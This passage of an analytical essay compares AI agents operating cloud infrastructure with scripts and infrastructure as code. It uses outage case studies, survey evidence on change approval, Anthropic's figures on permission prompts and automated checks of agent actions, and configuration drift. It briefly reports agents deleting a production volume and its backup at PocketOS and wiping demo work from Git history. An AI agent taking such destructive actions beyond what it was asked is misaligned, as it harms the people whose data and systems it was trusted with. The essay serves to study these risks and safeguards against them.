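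Finally, some actions are easy to reverse and others are not. Two unnecessary servers cost a little money until someone switches them off. A deleted disk can be recovered only if the provider delays the erasure or somebody has a copy, and a backup attached to the disk may be deleted with it, as happened at PocketOS. In *When AI Agents Meet Production Infrastructure*, Adam Gordon Bell, who works for the IaC toolmaker Pulumi, describes an agent that was supposed to remove one file from a project's Git history and wiped out several days of demo work. He argues that an agent treats a destructive command the same as one that prints "hello", because both are just tool calls. That is too strong, since the agent at DataTalks.Club advised against combining the two sites, but a team can't count on such a warning before every irreversible command.

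### One change on 1,000 servers

Suppose a team has to change a setting on 1,000 servers. An engineer could write a script that makes the same change everywhere, or have an agent work through the servers one at a time. Assume the script has a 1% chance of being wrong, and the agent has a 1% chance of making a mistake on each server, independently of the others.

The script damages all 1,000 servers with probability 0.01 and otherwise none, so the expected number of damaged servers is 0.01 × 1,000 = 10. The expected number is the same for the agent. The agent will almost certainly damage at least one server, because the probability that it gets every server right is 0.99^1000, or about 0.00004. But it will rarely damage many, because the chance of more than 20 damaged servers is below 0.2%.

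Which outcome is worse depends on what a mistake does to a server. If it stops the server from working, the agent's scattered errors do less harm, because a website will probably run normally with 990 of its 1,000 servers but will be down with none. If it leaves the server open to intruders, one such server may be enough to let them in, and the agent will almost certainly leave at least one open, compared with a 1% chance for the script.

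The script's error also takes less work to find. If a reviewer who reads the script catches nine errors out of ten, the expected number of damaged servers falls from ten to one. Getting the same improvement with the agent takes 1,000 checks of equal quality, or about 33 hours at two minutes each. Checking a random sample of 50 servers would find a damaged one only about 40% of the time. A program could check all 1,000, but only for the errors its author anticipated, and the agent may have made ten different ones.

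In a staged rollout, the change goes to ten servers first and continues only if they still work. If the check is reliable, a faulty script damages only those ten, so the expected number of damaged servers falls to 0.01 × 10 = 0.1, a hundredth of what it was. The agent, however, has a 90% chance of getting the first ten right (0.99^10 ≈ 0.904) and going on to the other 990, where it would damage 9.9 on average. Its expected total is therefore 0.1 + 0.904 × 9.9, or about 9. Staging hardly helps the agent because, with independent errors, success on the first ten servers is no evidence about the rest.

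| | Script | Agent, one server at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of any damage | 1% | 99.996% |
| Servers damaged if something goes wrong | 1,000, all in the same way | About 10, perhaps each differently |
| Expected number damaged | 10 | 10 |
| Expected number with a stop after ten servers | 0.1 | About 9 |

In practice an agent's mistakes are correlated, because an unclear request or a misleading label affects its work on every server. When Wang and colleagues rebuilt reported incidents, agents repeated the mistake in 18% to 33% of sessions that contained the original hazard. If all 1,000 servers had a hazard like that, the agent would damage hundreds of them. But it would have an 86% to 98% chance of damaging at least one of the first ten, so the staged rollout would probably stop it. An agent may also write a loop and run it on all the servers at once. Any error in the loop then spreads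 as it would from a script, and perhaps nobody has read the code.

### Two manual mistakes

Large outages unrelated to AI agents show how these conditions work in practice. On 28 February 2017, an engineer at Amazon's storage service, S3, was investigating a slow billing system. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption* (2017), the engineer followed an established playbook and ran a command to remove a few servers, but entered one of the inputs incorrectly. The command removed more servers than intended, including servers that supported the index of every stored object in the Northern Virginia region.

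AWS had to completely restart the index and a related subsystem, which it had not done in its larger regions for many years. Other services that depended on S3 also failed, including the launch of new servers. For two hours AWS couldn't update its public status page, because the tool for editing the page relied on S3.

The engineer was authorised and was using an accepted procedure. The tool lacked a check to stop users from removing too much capacity too quickly. AWS changed it to remove capacity more slowly and to refuse any removal that would take a subsystem below its minimum capacity. AWS also sped up work on dividing the index into cells, small partitions that limit how far a failure can spread. Its published remedies do not include a second reviewer or a move to reviewed code.

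Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, made its mistake while installing software. The US Securities and Exchange Commission describes it in its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), which Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings. A technician had to copy new trading code to eight servers and missed one. That server still contained a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the flag that had once activated it. On 1 August 2012, flagged orders reached that server and started the old function, which could no longer detect when an order was complete. It generated 4 million trades from 212 customer orders in about 45 minutes, and Knight lost more than $460 million.

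Knight had installed the code in stages, on a few servers at a time from 27 July. This didn't expose the problem because the stock exchange programme that needed the new code began only on 1 August. During the outage, Knight's staff removed the new code from the seven correct servers, which then started running the old function too. No one had acted on 97 automatic emails that identified an error before the market opened, which the SEC's press release mentions, though Knight had not designed them as alerts.

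Of these outages, Knight's is the best argument for IaC. A tool that applied one description to all eight servers would have updated the eighth or reported that it couldn't. The SEC names a simpler remedy, a written procedure for double-checking the installation. Neither would have limited the losses once the faulty orders began; Knight needed an automatic stop for that. It had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares were piling up, but the limit wasn't connected to the program sending the orders.

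### Four mistakes by automation

In April 2022 the software company Atlassian wanted to remove an outdated app from its customers' sites. According to its review (Atlassian, 2022), the team requesting the deletion supplied the identifiers of whole sites instead of those of the app, and the deletion API accepted both kinds without a warning. A script then deleted 883 sites belonging to 775 customers in 23 minutes.

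The script had gone through the usual safeguards. Colleagues had reviewed it, but they checked which API it called and how, not the identifiers. A test in the staging environment could not have caught the error, because those identifiers didn't exist there. Atlassian had first run the script on 30 production sites. That run went well because its list was made before the misunderstanding and contained the right identifiers, so it didn't show whether the second list was correct. Pausing after the first ten sites on the second list would have revealed the problem.

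Atlassian's monitoring didn't raise an alarm either, because the deletions went through a standard workflow. A customer complained after eight minutes, but the script ran for another 15 minutes. Atlassian had backups, and no customer lost more than five minutes of data. But it had only planned for restoring single sites, and its first method took about 70 steps, so some customers waited 14 days. The script had also deleted some customers' contact details, which they needed to file a support request.

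At Google, faulty code passed a careful rollout and then failed everywhere at once. Ventrata, a Google customer, reproduces Google's full incident report in *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025). On 29 May 2025, Google began releasing new code, region by region, for the system that checks every API request against the customer's permissions and quotas. The faulty part ran only when the system received a certain kind of policy, and no such policy appeared during the rollout. On 12 June, a policy with blank fields entered the system. Policy data spreads worldwide within seconds, so the checking system crashed in every region.

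The code had no handling for such an error and no feature flag, a switch that lets engineers turn on new code gradually. Google (2025) at first blamed an "invalid automated quota update", but didn't specify in the full report whether a person or a program made the change. Google did have an off switch for the new checks and had used it everywhere within 40 minutes. In one large region, the restarting programs then overloaded a database, which delayed full recovery there by about two hours.

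Google had staged the release of its program but not of the data the program read. Cloudflare, a network company, had the same gap. Its *Code Orange* (2025) attributes the company's outages of November and December 2025 to configuration changes that reached its whole network within seconds, although Cloudflare released software in monitored steps. This matters for IaC because the files in a repository are configuration, and a colleague's approval of a one-line change does not slow the change once the pipeline applies it.

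The AWS outage of October 2025 involved no new change at all. DynamoDB, a database service that many other AWS services rely on, has an entry in the DNS, the internet's directory of names and addresses. One program writes plans for this entry, and three copies of another program, the enactor, install them. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) describes how two of the copies interfered with each other in the Northern Virginia region:

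1. One enactor confirmed that its plan was newer than the installed one, but then ran into long delays.
2. Another enactor installed a much newer plan and started a clean-up of old ones.
3. The delayed enactor, whose check was now out of date, overwrote the newer plan with its old one.
4. The clean-up deleted this old plan while it was in use, which left DynamoDB's entry empty.

The deletion also left every enactor unable to install a new plan, so people had to repair the system by hand. DynamoDB recovered in less than three hours, but the failure had disrupted the systems that launch servers and connect them to the network, and those did not recover until the afternoon. AWS switched off the automation worldwide until it could fix the fault.

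A similar gap between checking and acting can lead an agent to duplicate a colleague's work. It might count three web servers, spend a minute choosing its next command, and start two more without noticing that the colleague has just done the same. Terraform offers some protection because it won't apply an outdated plan, but an agent that calls the cloud API directly has to check again immediately before it acts.

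Cloudflare's outage of 20 February 2026 began with an attempt to make a dangerous manual step safer. Some customers bring their own blocks of internet addresses, and Cloudflare staff used to remove these blocks by hand when a customer left the service. Tuber and Trumic (2026), in *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026*, explain that the company wrote a task to automate this. The task was meant to fetch only the blocks awaiting deletion, but it sent that filter without a value, so the server returned every block and the task began deleting them all. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on Feb 20 Cloudflare outage* (2026) calls this "a vicious logic bug".

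The code had passed review, but neither the review nor the tests covered a task that changed customers' data without a request from them. The task deleted the blocks one at a time, which allowed an engineer to stop it when about 1,100 of 4,306 were offline. If it had deleted them all in one operation, every customer with such addresses would have been affected.

The outages compare as follows:

| Outage | Scope | How long the mistake kept spreading | Time to full recovery |
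|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital, 2012 | 154 stocks | 45 minutes | None; a loss of over $460 million |
| Amazon S3, 2017 | One region | A single command | 4 hours 17 minutes |
| Atlassian, 2022 | 883 sites | 23 minutes | Up to 14 days |
| Google Cloud, June 2025 | Worldwide | Seconds | About 3 hours |
| AWS, October 2025 | Mainly one region | A single deletion | About 14.5 hours |
| Cloudflare, February 2026 | A quarter of customers' own address blocks | 50 minutes | 5 to 6 hours |

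Cloudflare's last figure is a range because Tuber and Trumic give a total of 6 hours and 7 minutes, but their timeline spans an hour less.

Famous failures like these are no basis for estimating failure rates, but they show that manual mistakes can be large too. In these cases, recovery time had little to do with how fast the mistake spread. Google's mistake spread the furthest, and within seconds, but the company had an off switch ready. Atlassian's mistake spread over 23 minutes and took two weeks to repair because nobody had prepared to restore hundreds of sites.

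### What code contributes by itself

Reviewers can read code before it runs, which is an advantage over an agent that chooses its commands as it goes. However, reviewers at Atlassian and Cloudflare read the code and missed the fault. A preview of the effects would have been more useful to them. A Terraform-style plan listing 883 whole sites to destroy would have been hard to overlook.

Code also makes every server the same, which would have helped Knight. But for the same reason, a faulty script damages all 1,000 servers, and nothing in a configuration file limits how fast its errors spread. The limits these companies added afterwards came from separate systems. AWS put minimum capacities into its removal tool. Atlassian (2022) reported in November that it had reduced the number of services able to carry out deletions and was preparing to delay the deletion of sites. Tuber and Trumic promise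 a circuit breaker that halts changes made too fast or too broadly.

By May 2026 Cloudflare had also finished a system that releases most internal configuration changes gradually, monitors them and automatically reverses any change that has bad effects. For one of its main products, changes reach customers with free accounts first. Teams could already release configuration changes this way, but it took each team a lot of effort, so the company did it inconsistently.

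Most of these limits would work just as well for an agent. If a tool enforces a minimum number of servers, it will block any command that would go below it, whether the command comes from an agent or an engineer. A narrow credential also restricts both, as does deletion protection if the credential can't be used to turn it off. Staging is harder with an agent, as the calculation for 1,000 servers showed. It works well if the agent chooses one change and a separate system rolls it out, but if the agent makes a new decision on every server, somebody has to keep checking until the last one.

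Staging also takes time, which a team may not have. Cloudflare's December 2025 outage began when the company rushed out a change to protect customers from a newly discovered vulnerability in React, a widely used web framework. An agent fixing a security hole would be under the same time pressure, because the other 990 servers would stay exposed while it checked the fix on the first ten.

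## Does approving changes in advance prevent failures?

Colleagues had reviewed the code behind the Atlassian and Cloudflare outages, so approval doesn't prevent every failure. Many companies also send their most important changes to a change advisory board, where managers and specialists, mostly from outside the team, approve or reject each proposal.

Two large bodies of evidence bear on whether advance approval prevents failures. DORA (DevOps Research and Assessment), a research group now part of Google Cloud, has surveyed software professionals for more than a decade. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British financial firms, examined the changes that a sample of firms made to their systems in 2019. Neither studied agents, but both addressed the same problem of who should check a change and when.

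### What DORA asked and found

DORA's *Accelerate State of DevOps 2019* draws on answers from almost 1,000 people. They rated statements about their organisation, such as that an external body had to approve production changes. They also reported how often they released software, how long a change took to reach users, how quickly they restored service after a failure, and their change fail rate, which is the share of changes that degraded the service and needed a repair. DORA used these four measures to sort respondents into low, medium, high and elite performers.

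DORA found no evidence that requiring approval from an outside body or a senior manager was associated with a lower change fail rate. People whose organisation required such approval were 2.6 times more likely to be low performers. People who clearly understood how to get a change approved were 1.8 times more likely to be elite performers. DORA recommends that a teammate review each change during development and that automated tests catch errors early.

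This agrees with DORA's earlier work. Continuous Delivery's *The 2014 State of DevOps Report is here* (2014), a blog post by one of the researchers, reports that outside approval slowed delivery compared with peer review and did almost nothing to improve stability. Johnston (2021), in *What the FCA found when analyzing 1 million production changes*, quotes the conclusion of the 2018 book *Accelerate*, by Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim, that outside approval had no correlation with the change fail rate and was "worse than having no change approval process at all". Johnston's company sells software that automates change control, so it would gain if companies dropped approval boards.

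These are correlations, and each person answered only once, so the data can't show whether the board or the poor performance came first. DORA observes that organisations often respond to failed releases by adding approvals. A company that set up a board after several outages would appear in the survey as having a board and poor results, even if the board was helping. DORA checked whether industry, company size and years of experience made a difference, but old, fragile software might be the reason a company has both a board and frequent failures. DORA also recruited people through mailing lists, social media and word of mouth, so most respondents probably worked in organisations already interested in its methods.

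The measure of failure is also coarse. In DORA's *Survey Questions*, respondents chose a band for their change fail rate, starting with 0–15% and 16–30%. A team that cut its rate from 12% to 4% would stay in the lowest band, so the survey could easily miss a useful effect of approval. None of the survey's six statements about change approval mentions peer review, so the evidence for peer review over a board comes mainly from the 2014 comparison.

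### A million changes at financial firms

The FCA worked from records of actual changes, which makes its evidence stronger than a survey on how often changes fail. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA publishes technology change management review* (2021), a law firm's summary, describes an analysis of over one million production changes, with questionnaires and industry workshops to help interpret them. The incident rates appear in Pinsent Masons' *New FCA report highlights technology change risk to consumers*:

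| Type of change | Share that led to an incident |
|---|---|
| All changes | 1.6% |
| Major changes | 3.8% |
| Emergency changes | 1.5% |

The FCA counted 13,767 incidents, about 2,600 of which followed major changes. These counts and the rates imply that major changes made up about 8% of all changes but caused 19% of the incidents. All three rates would fall into the lowest band of DORA's survey, so the survey's bands could not have separated these groups.

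Advisory boards approved more than 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and at some firms the board rejected none in 2019. The FCA questioned whether such boards work as a safeguard. *FCA publishes multi-firm review on implementing technology change* (Simmons & Simmons, 2021) reports that the FCA suggested the boards may act more as "flight control", which would mean coordinating changes more than judging whether each one is safe. Most firms had told the FCA that they were confident in their ability to assess risks, but the law firm Osborne Clarke suspects that they overestimated it, because the FCA's other findings did not support their confidence.

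However, a board that approves most changes may still prevent failures. Suppose a board considers 1,000 major changes and rejects 100. At the FCA's rate, about 34 of the 900 approved changes cause an incident. The 100 rejected changes would have caused about four more if the board chose them at random, but might have caused fifty if it chose well. Nobody knows how many they would have caused, because they were never deployed. Teams may also prepare more carefully when they expect questions, and that benefit would not show up as a rejection.

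The higher failure rate of major changes is also not evidence against the boards, because firms send changes to a board when they are risky. Participants in the FCA's workshops blamed the failures on the complexity of major changes and the difficulty of splitting them into smaller parts. Isolating the boards' effect would require comparing similar changes with and without board approval, and the FCA's published findings include no such comparison.

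The FCA also found that firms with strong governance and risk management made more successful changes, so its review does not support dropping controls. Firms whose governance arrangements had been in place for more than a year had proportionally fewer incidents than firms with newer ones. That is also a correlation, since a firm that keeps its procedures for years may simply be well run. But the FCA listed heavy reliance on manual review among the practices that contributed to failure, so the strong governance it credits probably does not consist of more sign-offs.

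Emergency changes often skip the usual checks, yet they failed slightly less often than average. The FCA suggested two possible reasons, that people are more alert in an emergency and that an incident is often already open. If one was already open, a fix that made matters worse might not have been counted as a new incident. The 1.5% figure is therefore not enough to conclude that an agent can safely repair a failing system without checks.

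Puppet and CircleCI's *2020 State of DevOps Report* (2020) also supports DORA's finding and relates more directly to infrastructure as code. It reports that the firms with the most effective change management relied on automated testing, had less manual approval and wrote their changes in code. Puppet sells a tool for managing servers through code and CircleCI sells automated pipelines, so both stood to benefit from that finding.

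### Distance, delay and batch size

DORA gives two reasons why outside approval doesn't help. The first, from its current guidance, is that people far removed from a change might not understand its implications. At Atlassian, even close colleagues failed to notice that the identifiers were wrong, and an outside board would have been even less likely to notice.

The second part is delay. When approval takes two weeks, finished edits pile up and the team releases them together. Suppose a team has 20 edits ready, each with an independent 2% chance of containing a fault. The expected number of faults is 20 × 0.02 = 0.4 whether the team releases the edits one at a time or all at once, but the combined release has a 1 − 0.98^20 ≈ 33% chance of containing at least one. If it fails, the team has to search 20 edits for the cause, and undoing the release also withdraws the good edits. When edits are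 released one at a time, the cause of a failure is usually the edit that went out a few minutes ago.

DORA reports that its 2019 data supported this chain from more approvals to slower, larger releases and more failures. The FCA likewise found that firms with smaller and more frequent releases had higher success rates. Part of this pattern may come from how changes are counted. If each release counts as one change, the team in the example has a 33% failure rate when it combines changes and a 2% rate when it releases them one at a time, although it makes the same number of mistakes. Small batches are still preferable because they make a failure easier to find and reverse.

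By this reasoning, a one-off operation by an agent has an advantage. The request for two more servers is a single change that takes effect within minutes, and the engineer who made it is there to see the result. An engineer who has to wait three days for a review of a one-line edit may bundle it with four others.

However, DORA recommends combining small batches with version control, automated tests and a second reader, and a one-off operation has none of those three by default. The comparison also depends on the request needing only a few commands. If the agent needs 80, the engineer may understand the sixtieth no better than a distant board would.

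### A plan, a prompt or a look afterwards

An engineer can approve an agent's plan before work starts, approve each command as it comes up, or review the result. Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on the first two checks, all from Claude Code.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August 2026, the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). When Claude presented a whole plan for approval, users rejected it 39% of the time.

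An approval rate of 97% might be sensible, because most commands are harmless. To find out whether people notice the harmful ones, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command that would not actually run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it.

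Anthropic gave the same commands to its automated check, a language model that reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed action and decides whether to block it. It blocked 937 of the 1,053, or 89%. The published totals are enough to work out how the two overlapped:

| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

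If the testers and the automated check had both been in place, and either could stop a command, they would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%. The automated check alone would have stopped 89.0%, so in this experiment a person responding to prompts added almost nothing to it.

Anthropic attributes the high approval rate to approval fatigue, meaning that people pay less attention as they see more prompts. The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Some of that drop may occur because people who click without reading reach their fiftieth prompt sooner, so they are overrepresented among the later prompts. Fatigue also can't be the main problem, because the testers approved about five out of six dangerous commands even early in a session. They may never have read the prompts closely, or the commands may not have included enough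 information for them to recognize the danger.

The testers were not working on their own systems and had little at stake, so an engineer in charge of a live database would probably do better than 13.6%. Anthropic also published the study to justify making the automated check the default, which it did on 14 August for new sessions on its individual and team plans. Still, a moderate bias in the study's design would not close the gap between 13.6% and 89%.

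The automated check does worse on real mistakes than that comparison suggests. In an earlier test, it missed about nine (17%) of 52 dangerous actions that agents had attempted at Anthropic. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check classified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as approved by the user. For instance, a user who writes "clean up the PR" has not approved overwriting the project's history. The check blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions.

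Anthropic still advises people to review Claude's actions themselves during high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, even though people were the weaker safeguard in its own experiment. The advice makes more sense if the person reviews a few important commands instead of a hundred routine ones, but Anthropic has not published a test of this.

DORA's guidance lists treating all changes equally as a common mistake in change approval, because reviewers then can't give the risky ones the attention they need. A permission prompt that looks the same for listing servers and for deleting them repeats this mistake many times an hour. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who lets the automated check approve the agent's actions in all his own coding, but approves them himself when the agent's work affects other teams.

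Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point turned off the approval prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts off. Engineers at a company that relies on these prompts as its approval process may have disabled them without the company knowing.

Approving a whole plan looks more promising, since people do reject plans. A plan shows how the steps fit together, so an engineer can see, for example, that it adds servers without connecting them to the load balancer. But the 39% rejection rate doesn't measure how many dangerous plans people catch. Users often reject a plan because they have changed their minds or prefer another approach, and Anthropic did not test whether users would notice a dangerous step hidden in a plan.

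An agent's plan is also less binding than a saved Terraform plan, because it is only prose and the agent can depart from it when something unexpected happens. At PocketOS, the agent decided to delete a volume only after it ran into a credentials problem, so a plan approved at the start would not have included the deletion. Plan approval therefore needs a rule, enforced by something other than the agent, that stops the agent when it tries to act outside the plan.

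Reviewing changes afterwards can't prevent the first failure, but it doesn't delay the work and lets the reviewer see what actually happened. It suits changes that are easy to undo. Anthropic's automated check lets the agent edit files inside the project freely because version control records every edit and can reverse it. Two unneeded servers are nearly as harmless, but a review on Friday can't restore a disk that the agent deleted on Tuesday. A weekly review also brings back large batches, since the reviewer faces 200 changes at once and the people who requested them have forgotten the details. No comparable figures show how many bad operations such reviews catch.

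A program can also enforce a limit that no approval can override. DORA's example is a check that blocks any change that would raise costs above a set threshold, even if a colleague has approved it. A cap on the number of servers also applies whether or not the engineer is reading the prompts.

### Does more AI make systems less stable?

Approval matters more if AI increases the number of changes or the share that fail. Encore's *State of AI Native Delivery 2026* (2026) summarises two years of DORA's findings on this. In 2024, every 25% increase in AI adoption was associated with an estimated 1.5% decrease in delivery throughput, the pace at which teams get changes to users, and a 7.2% decrease in stability. In 2025, AI adoption was associated with higher throughput but still with lower stability.

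The 2025 results come from DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025), a survey conducted that June and July. In it, 95% of respondents relied on AI, so the comparison is mostly between lighter and heavier users. Google Cloud's explanation is that AI speeds up the writing of software, and the larger volume of changes then overwhelms poor tests and slow feedback later in the process. It regards the survey as confirming this theory, but the correlation is only consistent with it, because teams whose software was already unstable might also have turned to AI for help. Nathen Harvey, who leads DORA, told TechTarget that the pattern did not surprise him, because teams are always under pressure to move faster and stability comes second.

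A much larger figure comes from Faros, which sells software for measuring engineering teams. It reported in 2026 that incidents per merged change were 242.7% higher, or about 3.4 times as many, at high AI adoption. Faros takes its data from the tools that teams use, not from people's estimates. But it has a commercial interest in the subject, and teams that use a lot of AI may differ from others in many ways. The changes may also have become larger, with more in each one that could go wrong.

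Some blogs credit this number to DORA, which makes it look like the finding of an independent survey. For example, Insoftex's *The State of Engineering Teams in 2026* attributes it to DORA's 2025 report, which it describes as an analysis of more than 39,000 professionals. The 2025 survey actually had nearly 5,000 participants. DORA did find less stability, but nothing close to a tripling of incidents.

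DORA does not seem to have published a 2026 annual survey that could settle the question. On its survey page, last updated in December 2025, DORA (2025) tells readers to wait for the 2026 edition, and Waydev, another company that sells engineering metrics, describes a pause. DORA did publish a report in May 2026 on the financial return from AI. According to the summary in DevOps Paradox's *What the DORA AI ROI Report Really Says* (2026), adopting AI worsens existing problems in organisations without mature platforms, clear workflows and strong reviews.

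More recent data suggests that teams are adapting. *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* (Confident Commit, 2026) reports on 22 million automated build and test runs that CircleCI recorded in August 2026. The success rate on main branches, the shared versions of the code, had recovered from a five-year low, and developers were repairing broken branches sooner. Code that passes its tests can still fail in production, so this doesn't contradict Faros. Most teams were still not delivering any faster, partly because changes remained much harder to review and integrate than to start.

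AI more than doubled the number of changes that Spotify's engineers merged each month, and the company reviewed its reliability controls in response. InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026) lists changes to testing, monitoring and the ability to roll back bad releases, which is closer to DORA's advice than to adding an approval board. A human approver working the same hours would have had less than half as much time for each change.

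All of this evidence is about AI that writes code, so it applies only loosely to agents that operate infrastructure directly. When an agent starts two servers through the cloud API, it adds nothing to the merged changes that Faros counts. But if the same agent deletes a database, the outage may well appear among the incidents. Incidents per merged change could therefore rise at a company whose agents often operate production directly, even if the code its agents write is no worse than before.

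## What happens when changes made outside the code accumulate?

An agent that calls the cloud API directly changes the running system but not the code. This out-of-band change creates configuration drift, a mismatch between the code and the system. The drift may cause no trouble for months, but the next person who works with the code has to deal with it, often without knowing it exists.

### Three descriptions of one system

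In their paper on reconciliation, Yang and colleagues explain that a system managed with Terraform exists in three forms: the configuration files, the state file and the cloud itself.

When cloud resources no longer match the configuration files, Terraform's state file may be out of date too. Terraform reads the resources' current values during every plan, but HashiCorp's *Run a refresh-only operation* explains that Terraform holds the updated values in memory and saves them only when someone completes an apply.

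### A fix that the next apply removes

Suppose the team now runs its web servers in an autoscaling group, an AWS resource that keeps a chosen number of identical servers running. The Terraform file sets that number to 3. On Friday evening a sale overloads the site, and an engineer asks an agent for more capacity. The agent runs one command:

```
aws autoscaling set-desired-capacity --auto-scaling-group-name web --desired-capacity 6
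```

The site recovers, and nobody edits the file. On Tuesday a colleague makes a routine edit to the same group, changing how long it waits before checking a new server's health. The plan includes these lines:

```
  ~ resource "aws_autoscaling_group" "web" {
      ~ desired_capacity          = 6 -> 3
      ~ health_check_grace_period = 300 -> 120
    }

Plan: 0 to add, 1 to change, 0 to destroy.
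```

A careful reviewer would ask about the capacity. But the total at the bottom of the plan is the same as it would be without the drift, because Terraform counts the group as one changed resource. The total also shows nothing to destroy, although AWS will shut down three servers to reach the lower capacity. If the reviewer approves the plan, the site will have too few servers for the next sale.

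| Moment | Configuration file | State file | Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the sale | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| After the agent's command | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| During Tuesday's plan | 3 | 6, in memory only | 6 |
| After Tuesday's apply | 3 | 3 | 3 |

To keep the extra servers, the colleague has to change the 3 to a 6 in the configuration file before applying. Terraform's "refresh-only" mode shows the drift and, if the user agrees, saves the new values in the state file. But HashiCorp's *Manage resource drift* warns that this leaves the configuration files unchanged, so the next ordinary apply would still try to undo the change.

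The same tutorial shows that a single command can mix a wanted change with an unwanted one. The command gives a server a new set of firewall rules that allow web traffic, but also removes the old set, which let engineers log in. Keeping the result would lock the engineers out, and reverting it would block web visitors. The tutorial solves this by writing both sets into the file, which is easy for someone who knows the removal was a side effect. But a colleague who finds the drift a month later might assume somebody closed the login port on purpose.

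Not every tool shows the reversal in its preview. AWS (2025) says the standard preview in CloudFormation, its IaC tool, compares the new template only with the last one deployed and ignores drift. A newer preview also compares both with the live system. In AWS's example, it shows a "dangerous memory reduction" that an update would cause.

Other tools undo manual changes without human approval. In August 2016, engineers at Reddit switched off their autoscaler, a program that adds and removes servers, before upgrading a system it depended on. According to *Why Reddit was down on Aug 11*, a summary of the company's report, the package manager detected the manual change and reversed it. The autoscaler then read half-migrated data and shut down many healthy servers within 16 seconds. The site was down for an hour and a half, then slow for about as long. The summary gives the year as 2017, but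 The Register's *Reddit explains outage* (2016) appeared the week after the outage.

### Why Terraform misses new servers

Terraform detected the changed capacity because the group was in its state file. The two separate servers from the earlier example were not in that file, so an apply would leave them running but remove the three that the agent added through the group. A user who asks an agent for "more servers" may not know which method it used, and so may not know whether the next apply will remove them.

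A new resource can still show up indirectly. In HashiCorp's tutorial, the new firewall rules appear in the plan as an unfamiliar identifier attached to a server that Terraform manages. If nobody had attached them to anything, the plan would not have shown them.

This gap has narrowed since Yang and colleagues described it in October 2025. Terraform gained a `terraform query` command the following month, according to Scalr, which sells software for managing Terraform. According to HashiCorp's *Import existing resources in bulk*, a user names a type of resource, such as servers in one region, and Terraform searches the cloud for it and can write the code needed to bring the results under its management. But the search runs only on request, covers only the types that the user lists and returns at most 100 results per type unless the user raises the limit. An engineer who searched for servers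 would find the two servers, but would have no particular reason to search for storage buckets without knowing that an agent had also created one.

### Why people bypass the code, and whether agents will do it more

Yang and colleagues interviewed engineers at a major cloud provider, though they don't say how many. The engineers gave three main reasons for working outside IaC:

- During an incident, they need a fix to take effect at once.
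- When tuning performance, they try many settings in a row, and each trial through IaC means editing and deploying code.
- When debugging a live system, they switch on extra logging or build a temporary dashboard, which IaC supports poorly.

Changes made outside the code are often valid, but drift arises because nobody copies the fix, the best setting or the useful dashboard back into the files. Working outside the code can also be more convenient. Adding a label to a server takes one API call, but doing it in code means finding the right file in a large project.

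The interviews did not cover agents, so their effect can only be inferred. The largest increase in changes made outside the code will probably come from tuning. An engineer may give up after five trials, but an agent can try thirty settings in an afternoon, and the last one stays on the live system. Debugging is also likely to leave more changes behind, because InfraBench's few clean-up checks suggest that agents often fail to tidy up. The number of incidents limits the number of emergency fixes, but when an agent makes one unattended, no engineer will remember that the files need updating.

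Agents could also reduce drift, because they make changing the code much less inconvenient. An agent can find the right file in a large project and edit it in a minute or two. The change still has to wait for review and deployment, though, and that wait is what an engineer in a hurry most wants to skip. AWS has also reported that agents without guidance tend to use the command line instead.

### How common is drift?

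Most available figures come from Firefly, which sells software for detecting drift and so benefits if drift looks widespread. Its *The agentic era widened IaC's maturity gap* (2026) reports that 48% of teams change production outside the code several times a week. One in five teams has no process for detecting or repairing drift, and only 7% can repair it automatically in under an hour.

The same survey's figures on harm are less clear. The article states that 35% of respondents tied drift to "multiple costly production incidents" in the past year. In Firefly's *The State of IaC 2026* (2026), a third tied it to "a costly production incident", and 8% reported significant downtime. Because the two accounts differ on the number of incidents, the figure is best read as the share who blame drift for at least one. Respondents also judged the causes themselves, and neither page explains how these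 few hundred people were selected.

Firefly's numbers also appear in research papers, where their origin is easy to miss. Bhagvanthakur (2026), in *Demo*, cites "industry data" that two-thirds of organisations experience measurable drift every week, and the reference given is Firefly's 2024 survey.

Datadog's *State of DevSecOps* (2025) offers better evidence because it draws on logs instead of opinions. Datadog, which sells monitoring software, analysed its customers' AWS logs from March 2025. It found that 80% of organisations used at least one IaC tool and at least 38% deployed resources to production by hand through the web console, so some did both. Datadog assumed that at least one of each organisation's monitored AWS accounts was a production account, so it counted an organisation as deploying by hand only if manual deployments appeared in all of them. This would exclude an organisation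 that made manual changes in production but none in a test account, so the true share is probably higher.

Datadog measured manual deployment rather than drift. A server that someone creates in the console causes drift only if the code is supposed to describe it and nobody updates the code. The method also leaves out changes made from the command line, where many agents work. Still, both the logs and the survey show that bypassing the code was normal before agents became common, so agents are adding to an existing problem.

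### What piles up

Suppose engineers and agents together leave two unreconciled changes a week, each on a different resource that Terraform manages. After ten weeks, the plan for a one-line edit lists 21 changes, and the author can explain one of them. The reviewer has to find out whether each of the other 20 is an emergency fix, a forgotten experiment or a mistake, and many of the people who made them will no longer remember why. The author may then decide that the plan is too risky to apply and make the edit by hand, which adds to the drift.

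If the team loses a region and recreates the system from its files, the rebuilt system will also lack all the undocumented fixes. In Firefly's survey, only 11% of respondents had a recovery plan that they had tested and validated.

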